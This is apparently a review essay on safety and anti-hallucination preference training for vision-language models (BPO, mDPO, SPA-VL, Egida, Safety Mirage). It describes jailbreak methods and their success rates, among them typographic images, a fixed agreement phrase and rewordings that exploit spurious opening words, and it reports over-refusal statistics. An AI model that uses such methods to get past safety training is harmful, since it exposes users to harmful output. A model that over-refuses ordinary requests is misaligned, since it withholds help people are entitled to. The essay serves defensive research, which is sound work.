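### What the rejected answers contributed

Pi and colleagues measured general ability with MM-Vet, which covers skills such as recognition, reading and spatial reasoning. They measured hallucination with Object HalBench, which checks the objects mentioned in a model's detailed image descriptions. They also ran SFT on the chosen answers alone.

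| Model | MM-Vet score | Answers with hallucinated objects | Hallucinated share of objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.7 | 45.9% | 23.7% |
| 7B after SFT on chosen answers | 33.3 | not reported | not reported |
| 7B after BPO | 36.8 | 31.9% | 15.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.8 | 45.2% | 21.8% |
| 13B after SFT on chosen answers | 38.3 | not reported | not reported |
| 13B after BPO | 41.4 | 27.3% | 12.9% |

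On MM-Vet, SFT on the chosen answers raised the smaller model's score by 1.6 points and BPO raised it by 5.1, so most of the improvement depended on training against rejected answers. The answer probabilities during training are consistent with this. BPO left the chosen answers about as likely as before while making the rejected ones steadily less likely. SFT kept making the chosen answers more likely, which Pi and colleagues regard as a sign of memorisation.

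Making the rejected answers less likely doesn't guarantee better ones, but the hallucination test gives some reassurance because it's based on new descriptions the trained model wrote. A safety study would likewise need to check what the model writes once its old harmful answer has become unlikely.

Another comparison tested whether the noise was necessary. The MM-Vet score was 32.4 when the rejected answers were LLaVA's ordinary ones and 34.3 when they were produced from noisy image features. LLaVA generated both sets, so a difference in style between LLaVA and GPT-4V can't explain the gap. The gap may mean that training works better when the rejected answers contain the fault it is supposed to remove. But it is only 1.9 points on a small benchmark that GPT-4 grades, and Pi and colleagues give no margin of error, so I would put less weight on it than on the comparison with SFT.

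The obvious way to apply BPO to safety is to attack a model, collect its harmful answers, and use them as the rejected responses in preference pairs. BPO makes this approach look promising, but it can't show that the resulting model would resist a different attack.

### Preference training can ignore the image

Training on preference pairs about images does not necessarily teach a model about images. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small VLM, on 10,000 such pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHalBench, a hallucination test scored from zero to six, the version trained without images did about as well as the version trained with them, or slightly better.

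The annotator chose an answer by looking at the picture, but the model can often learn which answer to prefer from the text alone. This problem is called unconditional preference. One answer may be more cautious, better organised, or more probable given the question. The DPO loss doesn't penalise this shortcut, because both answers in a pair come with the same image.

BPO may be less exposed because its rejected answers are the ones that habits learned from text make likely. But Pi and colleagues didn't train a version without images, so their results don't show how much of the gain depended on the images.

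Wang and colleagues propose a modified objective, mDPO, which adds two terms to the usual loss. The first compares images instead of answers. Write $v_w$ for the original image, $v_l$ for a degraded one and $q$ for the question. The log-ratio $\Delta(y \mid v, q)$ is the one from the DPO loss, with the prompt split into image and question. The image-conditional loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(y_w \mid v_w, q) - \Delta(y_w \mid v_l, q)\big]\Big)$$

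Both sides of the subtraction use the same question and the same chosen answer. If training makes the answer more likely for reasons unrelated to the image, both log-ratios rise equally and cancel. For example, if both rise by 2, the loss stays at its starting value of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If instead the log-ratio rises by 2 with the original image and falls by 3 with the degraded one, the loss drops to $-\log\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$ with $\beta = 0.1$.

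The other term is an anchor. Wang and colleagues observed that the chosen answer often became less likely during DPO, so the anchored loss looks at that answer alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w \mid v_w, q) - \delta\big)$$

The anchor value $\delta$ is zero by default. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 1, this loss rises to about 0.744, no matter how much further the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen. If the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 2, the loss is about 0.598. The term therefore pushes the model to keep chosen answers at least as likely as they were in the reference model, but doesn't force it to. The full mDPO objective is the sum of the ordinary DPO loss and these two losses.

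| Training of Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHalBench score | Hallucination rate, MMHalBench | Answers with hallucinated objects, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| DPO and both (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image term alone helps more than the anchor alone, but using both helps much more than the sum of their separate gains. This may be because the image term, like the DPO loss, depends only on relative likelihoods. A model can satisfy it by making the chosen answer very unlikely with the degraded image, without making it any more likely with the real one.

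The biggest change was on questions with a false premise about the picture, where the score went from 0.83 to 1.50 with DPO and to 4.17 with mDPO. Some of the fall in hallucination may come from saying less, however. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, Bunny's descriptions covered 75.6% of the annotated objects before training and 67.4% after mDPO. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of answers with hallucinated objects fell from 54.7% to 49.0% with DPO and 35.7% with mDPO, and coverage barely changed. (Pi and colleagues measured 45.9% for the same untrained model on a version of the same benchmark, so their result and this one can't be ranked against each other.)

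### What this means for safety pairs

Wang and colleagues ran no safety tests, but a model trained on safety data should be at least as likely to learn the shortcut they found. Many harmful questions are recognisable from their wording. If the chosen answer to such a question is a refusal and the rejected one is compliance, a model can get every pair right without using the image. It would then have little protection when the text is harmless and the harmful content is in the image.

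An image-conditional safety pair would keep the question the same and change the photograph. For example, the right answer to "Can I mix these?" is a warning if the photograph shows two cleaning products that release a toxic gas together, but not if it shows flour and sugar. If $y_w$ is the warning, $v_w$ is the photograph of the cleaning products, and $v_l$ is the photograph of the flour and sugar, the image loss falls only when the photograph affects how likely the model is to give the warning.

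Wang and colleagues got their best results when the second image was a random crop of less than 20% of the original. With that crop, 27.0% of answers on Object HalBench contained hallucinated objects, compared with 40.7% when the second image was unrelated. Cropping makes sense for descriptions, because a description should become less likely once the evidence for it is gone. It would be a mistake for requests whose text is openly harmful. The model ought to refuse these whether the image is intact, cropped or blank, but the image term would reward it for refusing less often with the crop. The anchor wouldn't prevent this, since it only protects the refusal with the original image. Developers would have to restrict the image term to pairs in which the image determines whether the request is safe.

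### Do models trained against hallucination resist jailbreaks?

BPO could arguably make a model harder or easier to jailbreak. A model that uses the image more might recognise a dangerous object it would otherwise have missed, but it might also read a typographic attack more accurately and follow it. BPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score for reading text in images from 22.9 to 29.5, although SFT alone raised it to 28.4.

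Neither Pi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues attacked their trained models. Other work on hallucination has mostly used similar measures. *RLAIF-V* (2024), which trains VLMs on feedback from open models, reports hallucination and helpfulness. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) checks whether its method makes LLaVA-1.5-7B less helpful, and reports scores of 83.0 before and 83.2 after. Evidence about jailbreaks comes from researchers who later tested some of these models for other reasons.

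Among methods with such a test, POVID is the most similar to BPO. It also inserts hallucinated content into correct answers and uses the results as rejected answers. *VLFeedback* (2024) compares it with other methods on RTVLM, a safety benchmark where a higher score is safer. POVID raised LLaVA-1.5's jailbreak score from 7.14 to 7.95 but lowered its scores on political and racial questions. HA-DPO, which has GPT-4 find and correct hallucinations, raised the jailbreak score to 7.72. But LLaVA-RLHF, which trains against a reward model for factual accuracy, scored 3.54 on jailbreaks, compared with 4.86 for the model it started from.

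These shifts are much smaller than the effect of safety data in the same study. Training Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO on only the adversarial safety portion of the VLFeedback data raised its jailbreak score from 2.14 to 5.31. Training on the whole dataset, in which such pairs are rare, made no significant difference to safety. This suggests that the content of the pairs matters more than preference training itself.

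*Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger effect. It tests LLaVA-1.5-7B and several further-trained versions of it on typographic attacks, optimised multimodal attacks and text jailbreaks paired with images. It combines the results into a score out of 100, where higher is safer.

| Model or method | Purpose | Jailbreak score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Untreated baseline | 37.4 |
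| RLAIF-V | Training against hallucination | 56.4 |
| VCD | Decoding method against hallucination | 28.5 |
| SPA-VL | Training on safety preferences | 91.8 |
| VLGuard | SFT on safety data | 97.6 |

The baseline is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, untreated LLaVA-1.5 averages 28.5 on the three jailbreak tasks, the same figure that the comparison gives for VCD. RLAIF-V therefore gained either 19 or 28 points, depending on the baseline. Either way, it scored far below the models trained on safety data.

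*Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* concludes that training against hallucination did not significantly improve resistance to harmful content. That fits the toxicity score, which rose from 58.0 to 62.2, but is hard to reconcile with the gain in the jailbreak score. The score for protecting private information also rose, from 26.8 to 64.8. If the model had become more likely to decline requests in general, that would explain both gains without any improvement in how accurately it sees images. This is a guess, because the comparison doesn't give RLAIF-V's results for each class of attack.

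Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, arguing that hallucinations and jailbreaks share a mechanism. They tested two methods that change how a model picks its next token, without any training. The first, VCD, compares the model's predictions for a clean image with those for a distorted one and favours tokens that depend on the clean image. Pi and colleagues took their idea of adding noise from VCD, so VCD is a useful stand-in for BPO. On LLaVA-1.5, VCD cut the ASR of FigStep, the typographic attack, from 82.2% to 30.6%, and the second method, OPERA, cut it to 34.8%. Results on MiniGPT-4 were similar.

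If this is right, hallucination fixes are surprisingly good jailbreak defences. But it conflicts with the VCD result in the table above, which shows no change or a decline. The attacks differ, which could explain some of the disagreement, but a 50-point improvement on typographic attacks alone would have raised a three-task average by about 17 points, unless VCD made the model worse at resisting the other attacks.

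The theory behind the claim also needs better evidence. Jin and colleagues define one loss for moving the model's attention to a chosen token and another for making a harmful answer more likely. They find that the gradients of the two losses point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.93), but they measured this on 50 commonsense text prompts with visual input switched off. Attending to an arbitrary token is very different from describing a bear as a person, so the result does little to show that visual hallucinations and image jailbreaks have a common cause.

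Making a text-only language model more truthful can even weaken its refusals. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil et al., 2025) trained a small add-on to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct give false answers, then applied it in reverse to make the model more truthful. At the strongest setting, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, while the ASR on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. The paper traces this to attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that contribute to both false answers and refusals, so weakening them to reduce falsehoods also weakened refusal.

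The damage depended on how strongly the model's internal states were altered. At a moderate setting, accuracy reached 15.6% and the ASR only 2.2%. Altering internal states directly is also much cruder than training on preference pairs, where the reference model discourages large changes, so I don't expect BPO to change LLaVA this drastically. But BPO's training data doesn't include the refusals that LLaVA inherited from Vicuna, so nothing in the pairs specifically protects them.

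## SPA-VL: DPO and PPO on a large set of safety preferences

SPA-VL is a dataset of preference pairs about harmful and borderline requests, each attached to an image. Zhang and colleagues built it in 2024 and published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the dataset, once with DPO and once with PPO, and both methods brought attack success rates (ASRs) close to zero in all of the team's safety tests. SPA-VL applies preference training directly to refusals, whereas BPO and mDPO use it to improve the accuracy of a VLM's answers.

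### Where the pairs came from

Zhang and colleagues started from a list of 53 kinds of harm, such as terrorism and copyright infringement. For each kind, they ran six searches in LAION-5B, a public collection of web images. They dropped images that contained more than five words, so few of the training images look like a typographic attack. They ended up with 31,894 images.

Nearly every image comes with three prompts, which makes 93,258 training examples. Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, a Google model, wrote an easy question from the image and its harm category. Gemini 1.0 Pro then rewrote this as a harder question and as a statement. It worked from captions, so about two thirds of the prompts come from a model that never received the image. The researchers jailbroke Gemini first because it avoids writing harmful prompts.

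In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a VLM rate the safety of SPA-VL's prompts from 1 to 5, first without the image and then with it. Adding the image changed the average rating only from 2.79 to 2.95. So most of the harm is evident from the text alone, and a model could learn to refuse certain wordings without using the image. Later work examined this bias.

The answers come from 12 sources: ten open VLMs, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, and the same Gemini model under a jailbreak prompt. MD-Judge, a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe 4.0% of QwenVL-Chat's answers, 15.5% of LLaVA-1.5's, and 49.0% of the jailbroken Gemini's. Because LLaVA-1.5 is only one of the 12 sources, only a small part of the training signal comes from its own answers.

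Zhang and colleagues sorted the 12 sources into five groups by how often their answers were unsafe, then paired answers from different groups. GPT-4V picked the more harmless answer in each pair, using helpfulness only to break ties. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers kept only consistent verdicts. When GPT-4V declined to judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision decided. Human reviewers checked 530 pairs for each prompt type and agreed with GPT-4V on 94% to 98% of them.

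That agreement is about which answer is better, and the better of two answers can still be harmful. MD-Judge flagged 11.7% of the chosen answers as unsafe, compared with 42.23% of the rejected ones. This means that in about 10,900 pairs, training may push the model towards a harmful answer. Some of these flags must be false alarms, since automated judges often flag harmless answers about sensitive topics, but nobody knows how many.

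The two percentages also imply that between 30.5% (42.23 minus 11.7) and 42.2% of the pairs set a safe chosen answer against an unsafe rejected one, and only these pairs can teach refusal. In the rest, GPT-4V's preference reflects helpfulness or a difference in the degree of harm. Chosen answers are also about a fifth longer than rejected ones on average, so training may also teach the model to write longer answers.

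### Results on LLaVA-1.5

Zhang and colleagues trained the language model and the projector for one pass over the data, with $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO. They tested the resulting models on MM-SafetyBench, AdvBench, and HarmEval, which consists of 265 questions from SPA-VL, five for each kind of harm.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, text only | 34.52% | 0% | 0.60% |
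| MM-SafetyBench, generated image | 7.74% | 0.60% | 0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, typographic image | 22.62% | 0.60% | 0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 17.26% | 1.19% | 1.19% |
| MM-SafetyBench, average | 20.54% | 0.60% | 0.45% |
| AdvBench, plain requests | 98.08% | 0% | 0.19% |
| AdvBench, with added phrase | 99.81% | 0% | 2.12% |
| HarmEval, unsafe answers | 44.15% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages reflect very few unsafe answers. All the MM-SafetyBench figures are multiples of 1/168, which suggests that the researchers used 168 questions per input type, a tenth of the benchmark. If so, the DPO model gave 4 unsafe answers out of 672 and the PPO model gave 3, a difference too small to show which method is safer. Zero unsafe answers on HarmEval's 265 questions is still consistent with a true unsafe rate of up to about 1.1%, at 95% confidence.

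The figures in the DPO column match those of a run on about 30,000 pairs, not the whole dataset, while the PPO figures match the run on about 90,000. Zhang and colleagues describe these two models as their safest. DPO on 90,000 pairs averaged 1.49% on MM-SafetyBench, or 10 answers out of 672, and gave 0.75% unsafe answers on HarmEval. The difference between 4 answers in the smaller DPO run and 10 in the larger could easily be chance, so tripling the data did not measurably improve safety under DPO. Still, choosing the run with the best test scores makes the result look slightly better than it is.

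The results before safety training are harder to accept. Liu, Shang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to only 1.91% of malicious questions sent without an image, yet in SPA-VL's tests it complies with 98% of AdvBench's harmful requests, which are also text-only. The questions differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. A different prompt format could be the cause. If so, training may have partly repaired a weakness specific to this setup.

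MM-SafetyBench has a similar problem. In the benchmark's original tests, typographic images were far more effective against LLaVA-1.5-7B than text alone, but here they were less effective. One possible reason is that GPT-4, the judge, was given only the model's answer, not the question or the image. In a typographic attack, the harmful activity may be named only in the image, so GPT-4 could rate a list of steps that never mentions it as safe. This would make the model without safety training look safer than it was. It could also hide harmful answers after training, although a clear refusal would be rated safe either way.

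### Data size

Zhang and colleagues repeated both kinds of training on samples of different sizes.

| Training pairs | DPO: MM-SafetyBench average | DPO: AdvBench with phrase | DPO: HarmEval | PPO: MM-SafetyBench average | PPO: AdvBench with phrase | PPO: HarmEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.94% | 99.62% | 43.40% | 19.94% | 98.85% | 43.39% |
| 1,000 | 18.75% | 96.73% | 26.04% | 18.75% | 98.46% | 41.89% |
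| 5,000 | 4.46% | 40.00% | 1.89% | 10.27% | 85.77% | 10.19% |
| 10,000 | 2.53% | 6.54% | 0.38% | 4.32% | 17.50% | 0% |
| 30,000 | 0.60% | 0% | 0% | 0.74% | 3.27% | 0% |
| 90,000 | 1.49% | 0% | 0.75% | 0.45% | 2.12% | 0% |

Training on 1,000 preference pairs barely improved safety on the two public benchmarks, and most of the improvement came by 10,000 pairs. With 1,000 pairs, DPO cut unsafe answers on HarmEval from 43% to 26%, while the ASR on AdvBench with the added phrase was still 97%. HarmEval's questions come from the same pipeline as the training prompts, so the model learned to refuse requests like those it was trained on before it learned to refuse others. Someone who tested only on HarmEval would have overestimated the protection.

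The runs in the table differ in both the number of examples and the amount of training, so the table doesn't show the effect of either alone. Each run made one pass over its data in batches of eight, so the model got about 125 updates from 1,000 pairs and about 1,250 from 10,000. Ten passes over the same 1,000 pairs might have done much better than one, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

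### Whose answers go into the pairs

In another set of runs, each with DPO on about 10,000 pairs, Zhang and colleagues changed which models supplied the answers.

| Answers from | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, with phrase | MM-SafetyBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three safest models | 32.50% | 65.38% | 9.67% |
| Five relatively safe models | 14.81% | 35.00% | 6.55% |
| Five least safe models | 9.04% | 60.77% | 6.70% |
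| All 12 | 0.58% | 6.54% | 2.53% |

(For what appears to be the same 10,000-pair run, the paper elsewhere gives 5.77% on plain AdvBench requests.)

Zhang and colleagues credit the diversity of answers, explaining that a model needs bad answers to learn what to avoid and good ones to learn what to do instead. The DPO loss supports the claim about bad answers, because widening the margin between two safe answers teaches the model to prefer one style of safe answer without specifically discouraging harmful ones. But the runs changed several things at once. Drawing on all 12 sources gives more styles of answer and also more pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. A run with only two sources, one very safe and one very unsafe, would have shown which of these matters.

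The two runs that did worst with the added phrase, at 65% and 61%, are also the two that left out LLaVA-1.5's own answers, which the researchers do not discuss. Training against a model's own mistakes was the idea behind BPO, and it could plausibly help here too. On plain requests, though, training on answers from the least safe models, without LLaVA's, gave a better result than training on answers from the relatively safe models, with LLaVA's, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

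The type of prompt mattered less. Training on 10,000 pairs of only easy questions, only hard questions or only statements gave an average of 3.7% to 3.9% on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 2.5% for a mixture. On AdvBench with the added phrase, training on only easy questions did worst, at 24.0%, and training on only statements did best, at 5.0%, slightly better than the mixture.

### Which weights to train

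Zhang and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen throughout and compared training the projector with freezing it too. In DPO runs on 30,000 pairs, the average rate of unsafe answers on MM-SafetyBench was 1.64% (11 answers) with a frozen projector and 0.60% (4 answers) with a trained one. Under PPO, the counts were 6 and 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training the projector helps the model detect harmful content in images, which is plausible, but these small differences are thin evidence for it.

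The results with LoRA, the training of added weights that BPO also used, show that testing only on text can miss unsafe behavior. After LoRA training with DPO on 30,000 pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused every prompt in AdvBench, with or without the added phrase. But attacks using generated images still succeeded 7.74% of the time, the same rate as before training, and 14% of the model's answers on HarmEval were unsafe.

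### Helpfulness and over-refusal

Both helpfulness scores rose with more training data. On 100 text prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, GPT-4's ratings rose from about 51 with 100 preference pairs to 70 with 90,000, for both DPO and PPO. SPA-VL's own test, HelpEval, compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4V's and counts only questions that both answered safely. DPO's win rate rose from 24% to 51%, and PPO's from 19% to 71%.

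Zhang and colleagues conclude that their model is more helpful than GPT-4V at comparable safety. That is hard to believe of a model with 7 billion parameters, except on questions like those in HelpEval, which resemble the training data. GPT-4V may also have answered the more sensitive ones cautiously. The scores are also erratic. PPO's win rate was 68% with 10,000 pairs, 52% with 30,000 and 71% with 90,000.

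Neither test measures over-refusal, and one of the researchers' examples suggests that it occurred. The picture shows a dog next to a sign that says it ate some pretzels, and the user asks, "What should be done to the dog?" Both models trained on 30,000 pairs began by refusing to give advice. The PPO model then suggested that the user seek help for mental distress. With 90,000 pairs, the DPO model explained how to watch the dog for symptoms, and the PPO model advised against punishing it and suggested keeping food out of reach.

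This is a single picture, but Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2-VL-7B on ContraSafe-VL, their own safety preference dataset. Over-refusal rose from 4.1% with 1,000 examples to 8.9% with 20,000, then fell to 6.3% with all 53,101. Perhaps a model first learns to refuse anything that resembles the harmful prompts, and needs many more examples to learn the exceptions. If so, over-refusal may explain some of the low ASR in SPA-VL's main DPO results, which come from training on 30,000 pairs.

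General ability fell a little. After DPO on 30,000 pairs, accuracy on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, fell from 46.1% to 43.1%, and the score on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, fell from 62.0 to 58.0. The largest drop was on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture, from 85.9 to 78.6. PPO lowered the POPE score less, to 82.8. Training on safety preferences seems to have made the model somewhat worse at what BPO set out to improve. The score on VizWiz, another set of questions about photographs, rose by three points.

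### Does it work on other models?

Zhang and colleagues also used DPO on two other VLMs. The MM-SafetyBench average fell from 14.29% to 1.64% on QwenVL-Chat-7B and from 16.22% to 1.04% on InternLM-XComposer-7B. With the added phrase on AdvBench, the rates fell from 72.73% to 4.61% and from 97.88% to 0.38%. These baselines are more believable than LLaVA's, because both models already refused about 95% or more of the plain AdvBench requests. Training made them refuse far more often when the added phrase pushed them to comply.

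Wu and colleagues tested newer models and included a useful control. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 20,000 examples from their own dataset, then continued training with preference data from several other projects, including SPA-VL. The safety scores below are the share of answers that a judge considered harmless, so higher is safer. JailBreakV mainly tests disguised text.

| Model and training | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV | Average of eight safety tests | Average of three ability tests |
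|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72.2 | 72.5 | 71.5 | 46.9 |
| with SFT | 94.6 | 54.3 | 87.1 | 46.7 |
| with SFT, then SPA-VL | 95.0 | 82.1 | 93.8 | 45.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 86.6 | 72.5 | 80.8 | 56.8 |
| with SFT | 93.5 | 62.9 | 89.0 | 55.5 |
| with SFT, then SPA-VL | 95.3 | 85.4 | 94.6 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 60.0 | 92.0 | 66.3 |
| with SFT | 95.4 | 63.2 | 90.5 | 64.6 |
| with SFT, then SPA-VL | 96.3 | 84.3 | 95.3 | 62.3 |

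On MM-SafetyBench, SPA-VL's preferences added less than two points to the gain from SFT. On JailBreakV they added 21 to 28 points, and SFT alone had made the score worse for two of the three models. This is some of the best evidence that preference data can do something SFT does not, at least for disguised text. It isn't conclusive, because the SFT examples and the preference pairs come from different datasets. Running SFT on SPA-VL's chosen answers alone would settle the question, but neither team reports trying this.

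The work on hallucination left open whether preference training on images is enough to make models more resistant to jailbreaks. In the same comparison, it was not. When Wu and colleagues replaced SPA-VL with RLHF-V, a set of pairs in which people corrected hallucinations, the safety average changed by less than half a point on every model. SPA-VL raised it by 4.8 to 6.6 points from the same starting point.

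Qwen3-VL had much less room to improve. Its average on the seven tests other than JailBreakV was 96.6 before this training and 96.8 after, and its VLSBench score fell from 95.3 to 93.4. Its accuracy on MathVision, a set of mathematical problems with images, dropped from 55.2% to 47.0%, although SFT caused most of that loss. For a recent model that already refuses most of what these benchmarks contain, SPA-VL seems to improve protection against disguised text but noticeably weaken reasoning.

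### What the original tests leave out

On AdvBench, "suffix" usually means the tokens that GCG computes for a particular model. Zhang and colleagues instead added the same short phrase to every request, telling the model to begin its answer with words of agreement. They did not search for a phrase that works on the trained model. An ASR of zero therefore shows that the trained model resists one well-known attack, which LLaVA-1.5 rarely resisted before training, but it is only weak evidence that the model would resist a computed suffix.

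The images were also fixed, since MM-SafetyBench's pictures existed before the training and were the same for every model. SPA-VL contains few images with much text, so the model is unlikely to have memorised what typographic attacks look like, which makes the test fairer. Its refusals still carried over to those attacks. The researchers did not report any test with gradient-altered images.

An earlier paper, *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), which introduced VLGuard, tested LLaVA after SFT against TAP, a black-box attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. The fine-tuned models were harder to jailbreak, and TAP needed more attempts. A white-box attack that computed harmful images against the fine-tuned models increased their harmful output, but it stayed below that of the original LLaVA. The SPA-VL paper reports no comparable result. *Adversary-Aware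 DPO* (2025) later included altered images in preference training.

*MSR-Align* (2025) reports that models trained on SPA-VL or VLGuard overfit to shallow refusal patterns and miss risks that take several steps of reasoning about the image to recognize. This finding helps the case for the paper's own competing dataset, which is built around explicit reasoning, but it fits with how much of the harm in SPA-VL's prompts is already visible in the text.

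### Egida: attack styles the model has not seen

Typographic images and one fixed phrase are a narrow test of whether DPO protects against disguises absent from training. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test on language models without vision. Its dataset, Egida, contains 2,949 dangerous requests rewritten in 20 attack styles, such as fictional framings and requests disguised as code. The researchers trained on 11 styles and tested on the other nine, with no overlap in harm topics either.

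Egida also bootstraps its training signal more directly than SPA-VL does. Its rejected answers are unsafe answers from the model being trained, and its chosen answers come from two other models instructed to respond as safely as possible.

DPO on the Egida pairs cut the ASR of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models by 10% to 30% on topics and styles not seen in training. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except on Qwen-2.5-7B, which kept improving steadily. SPA-VL needed closer to 10,000 pairs, but by the earlier calculation, a safe answer is preferred to an unsafe one in only about 3,000 to 4,200 of those, compared with all of the Egida pairs. The Egida models had also gone through preference training before their release, so they had less to learn than LLaVA.

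Egida and SPA-VL tested different kinds of variety, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues varied the requests in Egida and found that adding more topics and attack styles helped less than adding more pairs. SPA-VL varied the answers, and it improved greatly when they came from more sources. Adding sources also changed how often a pair contained a harmful answer.

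Over-refusal fell with more training data in SPA-VL but rose with more Egida data for Llama-3.1-8B. With 50,000 Egida examples, that model refused up to 35% of the harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts in one test set and 70% in a harder one. Qwen-2.5-72B stayed stable even with 100,000. Every request in Egida is dangerous and every chosen answer is a safe response, so the pairs never reward ordinary help. MD-Judge rates about half of SPA-VL's prompts as harmless, which may be why its larger run was more willing to talk about the dog. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tried mixing in general preference data and advise against it because every mixture they tested left the model less safe.

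Their results make it more plausible that DPO teaches something broader than refusing known prompts. However, attack success rates varied far more between attack styles than between harm topics, and the hardest style to defend against differed from model to model. The nine attack styles tested were also fixed templates that nobody adapted to the trained models.

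## Safety Mirage: refusals tied to the wording of a question

The Egida tests disguised dangerous requests as fiction or code, but a safety-trained VLM can fail after a much smaller change in wording. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that safety fine-tuning can teach a model to associate some ordinary words with refusing and others with answering, without teaching it to recognise harm. These associations are spurious correlations, because the words predict the right response in the training data but have nothing to do with why it is right. A model that relies on them can do almost perfectly on test questions worded like its training questions, then fail when the wording changes.

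Most of the evidence in "Safety Mirage" concerns supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on VLGuard. The paper also tests a model trained with PPO on SPA-VL, and only those results bear on preference training.

### What VLGuard contains

VLGuard comes from *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. Its training set has 977 harmful images, some of them from a collection of hateful memes, and 1,023 harmless ones. GPT-4 with vision wrote the questions and answers, using one prompt template for every image. Each harmful image has one question, and the answer explains what is wrong. Each harmless image has two questions, a safe one with an ordinary answer and an unsafe one with a refusal. Roughly two thirds of the about 3,000 examples teach the model to decline.

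Pairing the same picture with both safe and unsafe questions is sensible, because the model can't decide whether to refuse from the picture alone. But it then has to decide from the text, so any pattern in how GPT-4 phrased the two kinds of question becomes a clue.

Mixed fine-tuning adds VLGuard to LLaVA's full instruction data, while post-hoc fine-tuning trains the finished model on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples. Both methods cut FigStep's attack success rate (ASR) on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 90.4% to zero. On AdvBench requests with a phrase telling the model to agree, the ASR fell from 78% to between 11% and 13%.

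### How the questions begin

Chen and colleagues counted the first words of the questions in both datasets. In VLGuard, one common question word opens more than 80% of the safe questions, and one command opens only unsafe questions. In SPA-VL, the same question word is again by far the most common opening, but questions that start with it are paired with both refusals and ordinary answers.

SFT on VLGuard rewards a model for refusing unsafe questions however it identifies them, and the first word is an easy clue. The counts show only that this shortcut exists, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether a trained model uses it by replacing single words with a blank token and measuring how the probability of a refusal changed. The model became much more likely to refuse an unsafe question when they blanked the opening word associated with answers, and less likely to refuse a safe question when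 they blanked the opening word associated with refusals.

### What happens after rewording

The main test used LLaVA-1.5-7B after mixed fine-tuning on VLGuard. Chen and colleagues reworded unsafe questions from VLGuard's test set so that they began with wording associated with ordinary answers in the training data. The attack success rate was near zero on the original questions and 29% after one rewording. When a question counted as a success if any version worked, the rate passed 50% with three or more rewordings per question and approached 90% with many. Paraphrases without the associated opening remained ineffective, so neither paraphrasing nor extra attempts alone can explain the result.

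The first of these increases matters most, because repetition is enough to explain the rise after the first rewording. If each rewording had an independent 29% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 64% of the time, which is more than the 55% that Chen and colleagues measured.

The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with all weights trained. The last two rows are models trained with unlearning, their proposed remedy.

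| Model | ASR, original questions | ASR, three rewordings | Safe questions refused, original | Safe questions refused, one rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.25% | 90.27% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Mixed SFT | 0.23% | 54.98% | 4.48% | 91.76% |
| Post-hoc SFT | 0.23% | 46.83% | 2.69% | 90.83% |
| NPO unlearning | 2.49% | 12.92% | 2.51% | 11.69% |
| RMU unlearning | 1.29% | 10.18% | 1.25% | 7.56% |

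Rewording also made the model without safety training easier to attack, so part of the effect does not come from training on VLGuard. In a separate analysis with one rewording, the ASR was 74% for the model without safety training and 25% for the one with mixed SFT. Safety training still prevented most of the harmful answers on a first attempt, so "mirage" is too strong a word, although the protection is much weaker than a score of 0.23% suggests.

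Chen and colleagues' way of judging answers probably overstates how harmful the attack is. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether each answer that wasn't a refusal was relevant. Its instructions mention detail, grammar and whether the answer addresses the question and image, but not harm. If rewording turned a harmful demand into a milder question, a harmless answer would count as a successful attack. Most of the reported rates are multiples of 1/442, and VLGuard's test set has 442 harmful images, so the questions were probably the ones about those images. If so, a plain description of a hateful meme might count as a success.

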